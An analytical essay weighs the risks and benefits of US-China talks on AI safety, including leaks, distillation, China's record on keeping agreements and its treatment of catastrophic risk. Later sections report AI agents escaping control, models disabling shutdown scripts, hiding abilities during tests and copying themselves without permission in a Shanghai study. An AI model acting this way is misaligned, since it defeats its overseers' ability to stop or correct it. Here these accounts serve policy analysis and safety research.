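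Anthropic gave nothing away, so this was hardly a leak. Washington arguably gained by learning how much Beijing wanted the model. Chinese officials say they need such models to find security holes in their critical infrastructure. Former American officials told the newspaper that Washington hopes its intelligence agencies can use Mythos to get into sensitive Chinese networks. That would presumably be harder if China had already used the model to fix those networks.

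There is much less public evidence about recruitment. In *Topics for track IIs*, a guide to what unofficial AI meetings can safely discuss, Guest and Williams (2024) deliberately leave out the possibility that attending makes people easier to spy on, and ask others to study it. In an older case, from 2017, Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer in debt, sold secrets to a Chinese intelligence officer who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. But the first contact came through LinkedIn, so the recruiters did not need a conference.

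AI engineers may be easier targets than diplomats, because few are trained to recognise an approach by an intelligence service. Governments and companies can brief them before talks and ask them afterwards who contacted them. Influence is harder to guard against, since persuading people is partly what talks are for. La Nación reports that people in the AI industry are trying to persuade China not to publish its most powerful models. A Chinese scholar persuading an American that export controls are a mistake is a problem mainly if the scholar hides whom he works for, or if the American's career depends on invitations to China.

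### Which safety topics would help a rival

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives three examples.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Developers use it to discourage dangerous answers, but it also makes a model more useful to customers. A Chinese company could also use it to make a model follow Communist Party ideology.

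Tests can also become training material. If American experts gave China a good test of how well a model attacks computer networks, Chinese engineers could train a model to pass it.

RAND's third example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers mostly do this work to check whether a model is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers, who are short of chips.

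RAND also warns that safety technology may encourage people to take more risks. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons. But American officials were later reluctant to share the technology with Pakistan, because they feared that Pakistan would feel safe keeping its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, China might put a more controllable but still unreliable model into more of its weapons.

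*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines verification, shared protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluation. It considers whether cooperation on each would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create a chance for sabotage. It concludes that rivals can more easily cooperate on verification research and protocols, such as common standards for reporting incidents, than on infrastructure or evaluation.

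They don't assess interpretability or alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend). Using RAND's reasoning to place those two topics as well gives a rough order from safest to riskiest.

| Topic | What it could give away | Risk of making a rival's models better |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | That a system failed, and perhaps how | Low |
| Verification tools | Details of chips, data centres and their security | Low |
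| Evaluation methods | Ways to bring out a model's full abilities, and a target for training | Moderate, but high for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Interpretability | Insights that could lead to more efficient designs | Usually moderate, but hard to predict |
| Alignment training | Techniques that make a model more useful as well as safer | High |

Verification ranks as fairly safe because it usually confirms a claim that one side has already made. The Open Skies Treaty, for instance, let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. A tool that confirmed how much computing power a company used to train a model would not help anyone build a better model. But inspectors might learn how a data centre is secured, or one side might hide a flaw in a jointly built tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing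 the tool's code and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

RAND thinks it may be safer to discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting than to cooperate on technical work. This conflicts with the recommendation to cooperate on verification research, which is highly technical. But RAND objects to sharing methods that improve models, and most verification tools don't improve models. The stronger objection to these tools is that they could expose hardware secrets.

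Evaluation is the most difficult category, and it includes what Bessent has promised to discuss. To find out what a model can do, testers have to elicit its best performance, and their techniques for doing so can be valuable. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

Guest and Williams would separate tests of whether a model can help someone attack, for example by designing a biological weapon, from tests of whether it can escape human control, for example by copying itself to an outside server. China would have less use for a model that evades its own operators, so tests of escape are safer to share. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they are also among the tests the two countries most need. Sharing them still carries some risk, because a method for measuring how well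 a model acts independently could help engineers build more capable agents.

A safer option is to share results instead of methods. Karson Elmgren, who visited China in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI, suggests that both countries publish evaluations of new models after release, according to Hindustan Times. Readers would learn that a model had failed a test without necessarily learning how to build the test.

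An advocate could reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts this but argues that even a few months could matter. If the American lead is six to eight months, a method that saved Chinese laboratories two months would cut that lead by a quarter to a third. Few safety methods are likely to save that much time, but engineers should check before they explain one.

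### What a country reveals about itself

Delegates can give away secrets without stating them. If the Americans keep raising AI-designed biological weapons, the Chinese delegates may conclude that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. Guest and Williams point out that disclosing a new precaution can have the same effect, because companies tend to add precautions when their models become more dangerous.

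A rival could use this knowledge to attack a weak point or to avoid competing where the other side is strong. It might also act more boldly if it were more certain about what it faced.

This complicates the case for incident reporting, which may reveal a good deal about weaknesses, though little about how to build models. In the Chengdu case, the US government could say that the agents were American and help stop them without explaining which flaw had let them out. But Chinese investigators might not believe that account without technical details, and more convincing details might also reveal more. The two governments would do better to decide in advance which records to share than to argue about it while a hospital was shut down.

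Disclosure could also affect the race itself. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know more about each other's capabilities may take more risks. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only if a small lead in performance makes a team much more likely to win. Guest and Williams cite this result and therefore think ordinary national security is a sounder reason for keeping capabilities secret than the fear of speeding up a race.

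### What leaks without any talks

Chinese companies can learn a great deal from American models by asking them questions, without meeting any Americans. The fullest official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published on 8 September. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of extracting billions of words and word fragments from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The companies allegedly used resellers that hid who the real customer was, and copied the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

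NSA, CISA and FBI say GPT-5 was among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after DeepSeek had published both. Although the agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, and the general accusation doesn't depend on this date, the discrepancy is a reason for caution about the details.

Two days later, Anthropic made its own accusation, saying it had disrupted distillation by seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). These came from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that the accounts shared one fixed instruction for extracting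 Claude's reasoning, which is why Anthropic thinks they belonged to a single operation. The figures come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

China's commerce ministry responded to the American agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic's report. It called their claims groundless, said that companies everywhere use distillation, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry seems to have disputed that the practice was malicious more than that it took place.

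A two-day meeting about testing could not transfer as much information as 151 million exchanges. Opponents can reply that distillation copies what a model does, while an engineer can explain how to train one and which approaches failed. This is a good reason to keep training methods off the agenda. But Exame reports that Alibaba allegedly also used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model design, so it may already have had some of the help such an engineer could give.

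Chip smuggling gives Chinese laboratories computing power, which talks cannot provide. Hacking could be worse, because a thief who copies a model's trained parameters has the whole model. Google's security researchers warned in September that hackers increasingly target AI models and source code, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, though the warning was not specific to Chinese hackers.

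Cancelling talks would not stop these other leaks. Better security inside companies and checks on customers might stop some of them. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Anthropic has begun asking some users for official identification, and that the co-founder of a Beijing company lost access soon after the change. A leak through talks could still do harm, but because of the other leaks, refusing talks would protect much less of the American lead than opponents sometimes suggest.

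Distillation also leaks information from China to the United States. Hindustan Times reported Anthropic's claims that some Chinese laboratories had sent their own customers' questions to Claude, and that people in China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into it. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes another case, in which a user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research wrote about 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. One scenario included 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic therefore learned something about Chinese military planning that no delegate to talks would have disclosed.

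### What Washington might learn from talks

In July 2026, former American officials argued that talks would serve national security even if they produced no agreement. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", Chow reported. She wanted Washington to learn about China's successes and failures, and suggested that Americans would lose the chance to understand or exploit Chinese vulnerabilities if they stayed away.

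Supporters of talks can't use Chu's remarks to show that Washington learns more than it gives away, because she described the gain without weighing it against any loss. Her remarks may also make the gain smaller, since Chinese delegates who hear that Americans see a safety dialogue as a way to find weaknesses will probably say less. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says China already worries that American AI companies could share customers' data with their government or military, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*.

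Which country gains more from talks probably depends on the subject. Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models, so American testers can examine them without talks, as the US government's testing centre did with DeepSeek V4. American companies keep their best models private, so China has more to learn from a technical discussion. The United States has more to learn about matters it can't study through published models, such as what Chinese officials fear and who could order a laboratory to stop.

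In comparing the two countries, RAND also concluded that the United States clearly leads in technical safety but could learn from China's experience with regulation. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still discussing how such a system might work. If Chinese officials explained which reports had proved useful, Washington could design a better rule for American companies without revealing anything about their models.

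Chinese officials may not be so forthcoming. Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier official dialogue, has complained about China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy", according to an article carried by Hindustan Times. A delegate who only reads prepared statements reveals little that Washington could not learn from a press release. The US government trusts unofficial meetings least, but Americans may learn the most from them because scholars and retired officials can usually speak more freely.

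### How to tell which side gains more

Outsiders can't work out whether the United States would learn more from talks than it would give away, because most of the relevant evidence is secret. The American government could judge this much better. Before a meeting, analysts could write down their forecasts on a few specific questions, such as whether Beijing will restrict open-weight models, and how confident they are. Afterwards they could record what changed their minds, and a year later check whether the changes made their forecasts more accurate. Without written forecasts, participants might remember a meeting as useful just because it was interesting.

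Officials would also need to check whether information had leaked. They could ask participants what the Chinese side wanted to know, since repeated questions about one training method would suggest that someone was collecting information. They could then watch whether unpublished methods discussed at a meeting appeared in Chinese models sooner than methods nobody had discussed. This would be imperfect evidence, because Chinese engineers might have discovered a method themselves or obtained it by hacking.

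An espionage case that began at an AI dialogue would give opponents of talks much better evidence than an anonymous allegation, though it might justify stricter screening rather than an end to talks. Chu's argument would be hard to defend if, after a year of meetings, analysts had learned nothing important that they hadn't already read in Chinese publications. The government could give Congress the evidence on both questions in a classified briefing, so that senators like Blumenthal and Kim could at least argue about the same evidence.

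## Whether China keeps comparable agreements

Senator Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and many opponents of talks expect Beijing to break any agreement it signs. McGuire writes that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments, though he gives no examples. R Street describes treaty breaches by Japan and the Soviet Union, which are not evidence of China's own record.

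A better test is how Beijing has behaved in its own dealings with Washington. Five cases seem similar enough to some part of the AI talks to be worth comparing.

| Case | What it resembles | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 accord on commercial hacking | Binding limits on hidden digital activity | Security firms can count break-ins but can't always tell who ordered them |
| Military hotlines | The AI incident channel | Someone answers or doesn't |
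| Nuclear arms control consultations | The official AI dialogue | The next meeting takes place or doesn't |
| Controls on fentanyl ingredients | Keeping dangerous tools from criminals | New rules are public, but enforcement is hard to see |
| Trade promises of 2025 | One-off steps, such as naming staff for the incident channel | Customs figures and published rules |

### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

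In September 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The agreement did not restrict spying for national security. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains very similar language, so both governments put the commitment in writing. They have not done so with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

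Xi had a strong reason to agree. Washington had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in May 2014, and in the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that it was about to impose sanctions. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing sent a senior party official to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's visit.

The best measurement of what followed comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It tracks 72 hacking groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and May 2016, these groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American. The number of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

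But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye attributes it to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, and treats the accord as one point in a longer change. The timing fits the 2014 indictments well, but it fits less well with the new military branch for cyber operations that Segal and Laskai mention, which Xi created only at the end of 2015. Some of the fall may also not be real, since FireEye's data depended on who its customers were and the hackers may have become better at hiding.

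By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the accord. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, but also that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post. Later that month the US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) reported that the theft was becoming more frequent and more sophisticated. The report relied on security firms' observations, a survey and criminal charges, which were less systematic evidence than FireEye's count, and the Trade Representative's office was also defending new tariffs. But in December Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise to London, according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018).

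Segal and Laskai offer two explanations. Beijing may never have meant to stop, and may have used the accord to get credit for moving the work from noisy military hackers to more careful ones in the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have decided it had little to gain from complying once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. The timing counts somewhat against the second explanation, because security firms cited by USTR noticed new attacks from mid-2017, about a year before the first of those tariffs. On that evidence, the restraint lasted about two years.

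The accord also included something close to an AI incident channel. Each government promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and senior officials were to review the speed and quality of those responses twice a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. In June 2016 China sent senior leaders to the second round of talks even though the American homeland security secretary had pulled out, as NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reported. The Trump administration held one session of a successor dialogue in October 2017, and then the meetings lapsed. Figures on how quickly each side responded would be the best available evidence on how an AI incident channel might work, but none seem to be public.

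### Hotlines in a crisis

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. A direct telephone line had connected the two presidents since 1998, but for hours American diplomats could not get a senior Chinese official to take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States said in a letter that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

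The two militaries agreed on their own hotline in 2008 and completed an annex on crisis communications in 2015. But the Chinese military refused an American call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. China's defence ministry said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation. The two leaders agreed to restore high-level military contacts at Woodside that November.

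Nobody has shown that Beijing broke a promise in either case, since agreeing to have a hotline does not commit a government to answering it. But Beijing seems to treat answering as a favour it can withhold when it is angry, which is worrying because that is when a hotline matters most. This habit is older than the rivalry with Washington. During border fighting in March 1969, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin tried to telephone the Chinese leaders, and the Chinese operator refused to connect him.

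The 2001 collision is the closer match for an AI accident because nobody planned it. But it differs from the Chengdu hospital case, where Washington would be calling to admit a fault, because in 2001 each side blamed the other. The Chinese officials may also have been waiting for instructions. If so, the remedy is to give the person on duty permission to talk.

### Nuclear consultations and Taiwan

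On 6 November 2023, American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas for reducing risk. In June Washington approved two arms sales to Taiwan worth about $300 million, mostly spare parts for fighter jets, SpaceWar reported. On 17 July China's foreign ministry announced that it was holding off on another round of talks. It said repeated arms sales had damaged the "political atmosphere" for them, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024).

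China had not promised a second meeting, so suspending the talks was not a breach either. But it shows how easily Beijing will drop talks about catastrophic risk to protest about something else. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) argues that arms sales may not have been the only reason, and points to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. If so, the outlook for the AI dialogue is slightly better, because the two governments can improve an agenda more easily than they can settle the question of Taiwan.

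The suspension of official meetings also did not end all engagement on arms control. The foreign ministry said China was still ready to discuss the subject on the basis of mutual respect, according to Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024). Four months later in Lima, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons.

The obvious danger to the AI dialogue is the Taiwan arms package that was still under White House review in September 2026, which is worth more than 45 times as much as the June 2024 sales. If Trump approves it and the AI meetings continue, that will be good evidence that Beijing values them more than it valued the nuclear talks.

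### Fentanyl ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. Mexican gangs make much of it from precursor chemicals that Chinese companies sell. Washington is asking Beijing to police private companies whose products criminals abroad turn into a deadly drug. It might ask for roughly the same thing with dangerous AI models.

The White House announced in 2017 that Trump and Xi had agreed to control exports of new drug precursors and share intelligence on trafficking. China restricted the whole family of fentanyl drugs in 2019. Direct shipments to the United States then fell sharply, and the trade moved to precursors. Beijing suspended cooperation on drug control in August 2022 because of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed it after the Woodside summit.

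The latest round began when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China promised to stop the flow of fentanyl precursors, and the United States cut its fentanyl tariff from 20% to 10%. China then imposed controls on 13 precursors, and in March 2026 it announced that it had arrested seven people and closed more than 200 websites. Chinese police also gave the FBI what American prosecutors called "critical intelligence" for a case in Ohio against six Chinese citizens and two Chinese companies.

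Harding and Smith list these steps but still think Beijing treats enforcement as "a mere bargaining chip". Beijing had announced no convictions by May 2026, and chemists can switch to "designer" precursors that no list covers. Harding and Smith also cite a 31% rise in American fentanyl seizures in 2025, but this is weak evidence because seizures also rise when police get better at finding drugs.

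The bargaining-chip theory fits the 2022 suspension very well. It fits the March 2026 arrests less well, because the Supreme Court had ruled in February that the president could not impose tariffs under the emergency law behind the fentanyl tariff. Beijing may have made the arrests with the May summit in mind instead. Whatever Beijing's motives, American officials can read a new Chinese regulation the day it appears, but may wait years to learn whether inspectors are visiting factories.

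### Promises that anyone can check

Even Harding and Smith, who are critical of China, say Beijing has generally carried out the commitments from Busan that are easy to verify, such as buying American products and suspending certain rules. As of May 2026, it seemed on track to buy the soybeans it had promised. Either side can reverse these steps, and some expire or need renewal in late 2026.

Harding and Smith are less impressed by China's conduct in the case of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. After the Dutch government intervened in the company, China restricted exports from its Chinese factories, then agreed after Busan to let trade resume. In March 2026 Nexperia cut its Chinese operations off from its computer network, saying that people there had removed hard disks and moved more than 100 machines to another network. Harding and Smith think this raises doubts about China's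 enforcement of its commitments. But China had agreed only to let trade resume, which did not commit it to making the factories obey their Dutch head office.

An agreement that is easy to check may still not be kept. In a January 2020 trade deal, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It fell far short, partly because of the pandemic, but everyone could at least see the shortfall in the trade figures.

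### The pattern, and a problem with it

Obama and Xi announced three different types of commitment at their 2015 summit, which allows a rough comparison. The first was a visible action, a nearly complete ban on trade in ivory, and China closed its legal ivory market at the end of 2017. The second, the promise not to hack for trade secrets, required continuing restraint that outsiders could barely see, and by then the hacking had apparently resumed. The third was the annex on crisis communications, but the American defence secretary still could not get a call through in 2023.

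Beijing may have kept its promise on ivory because it had little to lose, rather than because others could check. Ivory carvings matter much less to the Chinese government than jet engine designs do. China's failure to make all the purchases it promised in 2020 supports this explanation, since they were expensive and easy for others to check.

Nuclear testing is a useful case for telling the two apart because both the stakes and the visibility are high. China signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 and has announced none since. Like the United States, it has never ratified the treaty. American officials have accused China of small secret tests, which are hard to detect. Nobody disputes that it has stopped large tests, which seismometers around the world would pick up. This suggests that visibility matters, even if stakes do too, and that China can show restraint for decades. However,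 one case is weak evidence, and China may have had little need for more large tests.

### McGuire's explanation

McGuire thinks Beijing distrusts arms control itself. He cites the strategists who see it as a struggle between great powers, and argues that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing substantive until that crisis gave their leaders what he calls a "visceral sense of responsibility". He also argues that the 2024 nuclear statement is no model for AI, because there is no other military capability where both countries would willingly give up AI's advantages.

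China has had a nuclear scare of its own. After the border fighting of 1969, Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and by October Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing. Fear brought China into border negotiations with the Soviet Union that autumn, but it produced no arms control between the two, whereas Washington and Moscow did turn to arms control after their own scare. This history weakens the hope that a bad AI accident would make Beijing cooperative.

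The strategists' view of arms control as a struggle also doesn't imply that China will cheat. A government that thinks this way should sign only agreements that suit it, and would then have its own reasons to comply. The view predicts that China will sign few agreements more than it predicts that China will break the ones it signs. China's refusal to hold a second round of nuclear consultations fits this view better than the hacking accord does.

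### Doing without trust

The claim that China can't be trusted settles only whether to make agreements that nobody can check, though people who make it often treat it as settling the whole question. Trusting a government means expecting it to keep its word even when no one can check, and verification makes checking possible.

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact for two countries that expect each other to cheat. Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would have the governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own evaluations, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified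 work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that cheating only has to be detectable and have serious enough consequences that complying is the better choice.

Suppose a country gains G from cheating whether or not anyone notices, and loses L if the other side finds out, which happens with probability p. On average, the country benefits from cheating if G is greater than p × L. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than ten times the gain if the chance is 10%.

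The hacking accord shows how this can work for a while. Security firms detected many intrusions, and Washington had prepared a specific penalty that Xi could avoid by curbing the hacking. From 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints, which weakened the deterrent because China had less reason to think that stopping the hacking would spare it from penalties.

An AI agreement would be harder to enforce. Large new data centres are difficult to hide, but the share of research that AI does appears only in a company's own records. If cheating could bring a lasting military advantage, the gain from it (G) may be larger than any penalty, especially since the winner might be too strong to punish. McGuire's plan also depends on detecting cheating, so he and Wagman disagree less about China's character than about whether Washington could detect it without first building a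 much longer lead.

Many kinds of engagement need neither trust nor verification. Track II meetings involve no commitments that either side could break. If Chinese experts describe a way of testing models, American engineers can try it and see whether it works. A government that receives a warning about a runaway AI agent can see whether the attack stops. The incident channel could still fail because Beijing may not answer, as in 2001 and 2023, so Washington would be unwise to count on it during a dispute over Taiwan.

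Binding limits need verification, but some need much less than others. Outsiders could not easily tell whether Chinese commanders were leaving military decisions to a machine, or whether a laboratory had slowed its training. If Moonshot promised to withhold the weights of a dangerous model and then published them, outsiders would know within hours. They would be much less likely to notice if the company quietly gave a copy to the Chinese military.

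## How seriously China treats catastrophic AI risk

A government that fears a danger has its own reason to keep an agreement about it, even if nobody can check whether it complies. The value of talks therefore depends partly on whether China acts on the dangers Americans want to discuss, especially loss of control over AI. The evidence comes from speeches, rules, research and company practice. A good way to judge it is to ask whether a government or company indifferent to the danger would have done the same.

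### Xi's speech and the regulators' warnings

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke connects this objection with American blacklists and export controls.

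Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, thinks this was the first time Xi had publicly mentioned "loss of control" as a risk of AI in particular, but she isn't sure what he meant by it. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's leading theory journal seemed to use human control broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. That is quite different from the fear that a model will pursue goals its developers never gave it.

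Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, who commented in the same DigiChina *Forum* as Arcesati, attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models. She says officials saw the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and became more interested as those models approached the frontier. If she is right, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead could make Beijing less worried about its own laboratories, a drawback he doesn't consider.

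Chinese regulators have been more specific than Xi. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement, Hindustan Times reported. In Geneva two years earlier, Chinese officials had dismissed such dangers as academic. The Hugging Face intrusion probably did more to change their view than any American briefing, since Chinese officials cite it.

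Speeches are still the weakest of the four kinds of evidence, because a government that wanted only to look responsible would make them too. But Chinese officials treat Xi's words as guidance. Eight weeks after his speech, a government standards committee published a framework that repeats his sentence about monitoring, early warning and human control almost word for word. So the speech affected what regulators wrote, although the framework isn't binding.

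### Which rules bind anyone

The standards committee, TC260, works under the internet regulator's guidance. It released the third version of its framework on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), ten days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington.

The two earlier versions already mentioned loss of control. In 2024 the drafters would not rule out that a future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and seek power. In 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

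Much of what TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says about catastrophic risk would be familiar to an American safety researcher. It lists models that have already disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hidden their abilities when they noticed a test, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. It also says that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for research into agreed norms on catastrophic risk.

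Other parts of China's safety framework would be less welcome in Washington. The framework calls AI innovation the "first priority" and lists as a safety risk countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. China's delegation in Geneva brought up chip controls, and a delegate to another safety dialogue could do the same and cite the framework as the reason.

The framework is advisory. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version as "not a binding regulatory document" but said it might preview later standards and regulations. China's binding rules mostly concern other dangers.

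| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing of new public models | Binding | Mainly political content and social harms |
| Safety framework, 2024 to 2026 | Advisory | Loss of control, self-improvement, cyberattacks |
| Guide to AI emergencies, September 2025 | Advisory | Harmful content, data leaks, cyberattacks |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Law, but with no new duties for developers | General support for AI and its oversight |
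| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidelines for developers | "Operational loss of control", data poisoning, users' right to decide |
| National standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished | Still in drafting |

The 2025 emergency guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity. One example of the highest level is misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. The guide mentions cyberattacks by AI only briefly and doesn't mention loss of control, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore.

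The policy on agents goes further, directing developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The planned mandatory standard would matter more. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to a version of the same article in The Standard. If it makes developers prove before release that they can stop a runaway agent, it will be much better evidence that China takes catastrophic risk seriously than anything in the framework, but a standard that deals mostly with data leaks would be similar to China's earlier rules.

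These documents are harder to judge because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and official standards also use it for political control. HRIC (2026), an advocacy group for human rights in China, cites research showing that standards for generative AI treat departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. A Chinese company that has passed a "safety" test may therefore have shown mainly that its model follows the Party's account of events such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown.

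### A safety association without a testing laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) study. The comparison is only partly accurate, because the British institute and the American one, CAISI, are government bodies with their own testers, whereas the association, whose Chinese name translates as a "research network", links existing institutions without replacing them.

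So far the association's most visible work has been to represent Chinese AI safety to foreigners. In July 2025 it hosted the first main session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. There is no public sign that the association can demand a model from a company or delay a release. CAISI can't block a release either, but it has published detailed tests of Chinese models, and the association has published nothing comparable about American ones.

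Other Chinese bodies do test models. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory studies whether models try to copy themselves. Its director, Zhou Bowen, now also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. If Washington wants an exchange on testing, it should ask for people from these two bodies rather than accept a delegation from the association.

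### What the research shows

Chinese scientists are publishing more on these dangers. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times's account of Concordia AI's 2026 annual report. The count depends on which papers Concordia AI includes, and the rise would mean less if Chinese research on AI in general had grown as fast.

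The papers' content is more convincing than their number. In one study, the Shanghai AI Laboratory put 21 language models in situations where copying themselves would be useful, such as when someone was about to cut their computing resources. More than half showed some tendency to copy themselves without permission.

Other groups work on keeping safeguards in open-weight models after users alter them. Researchers at South China University of Technology taught a model to answer dangerous questions with something harmless and irrelevant, such as a coffee recipe for someone who asks how to build a bomb. The training is designed so that the model loses its general ability to follow instructions if an attacker later tries to retrain it for harmful purposes. The method did better than others on several tests, though that doesn't mean it would stop a determined attacker. Few people would work on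 this problem just to impress foreigners.

The papers are good evidence that many Chinese scientists take catastrophic risk seriously, but much weaker evidence of the government's views. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), an analysis for an American group that studies technology competition, argues that people who worry about frontier risk have far less power than the security services and the ministries promoting AI. According to *AI Safety in China*, a state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered such a loss of control unlikely in the near term.

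### What the companies do

Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year. One set of results for one model was enough to count. Some of the other five may test without publishing. DeepSeek reportedly does, according to Lee, but outsiders can't learn from unpublished tests or tell whether the company acted on them.

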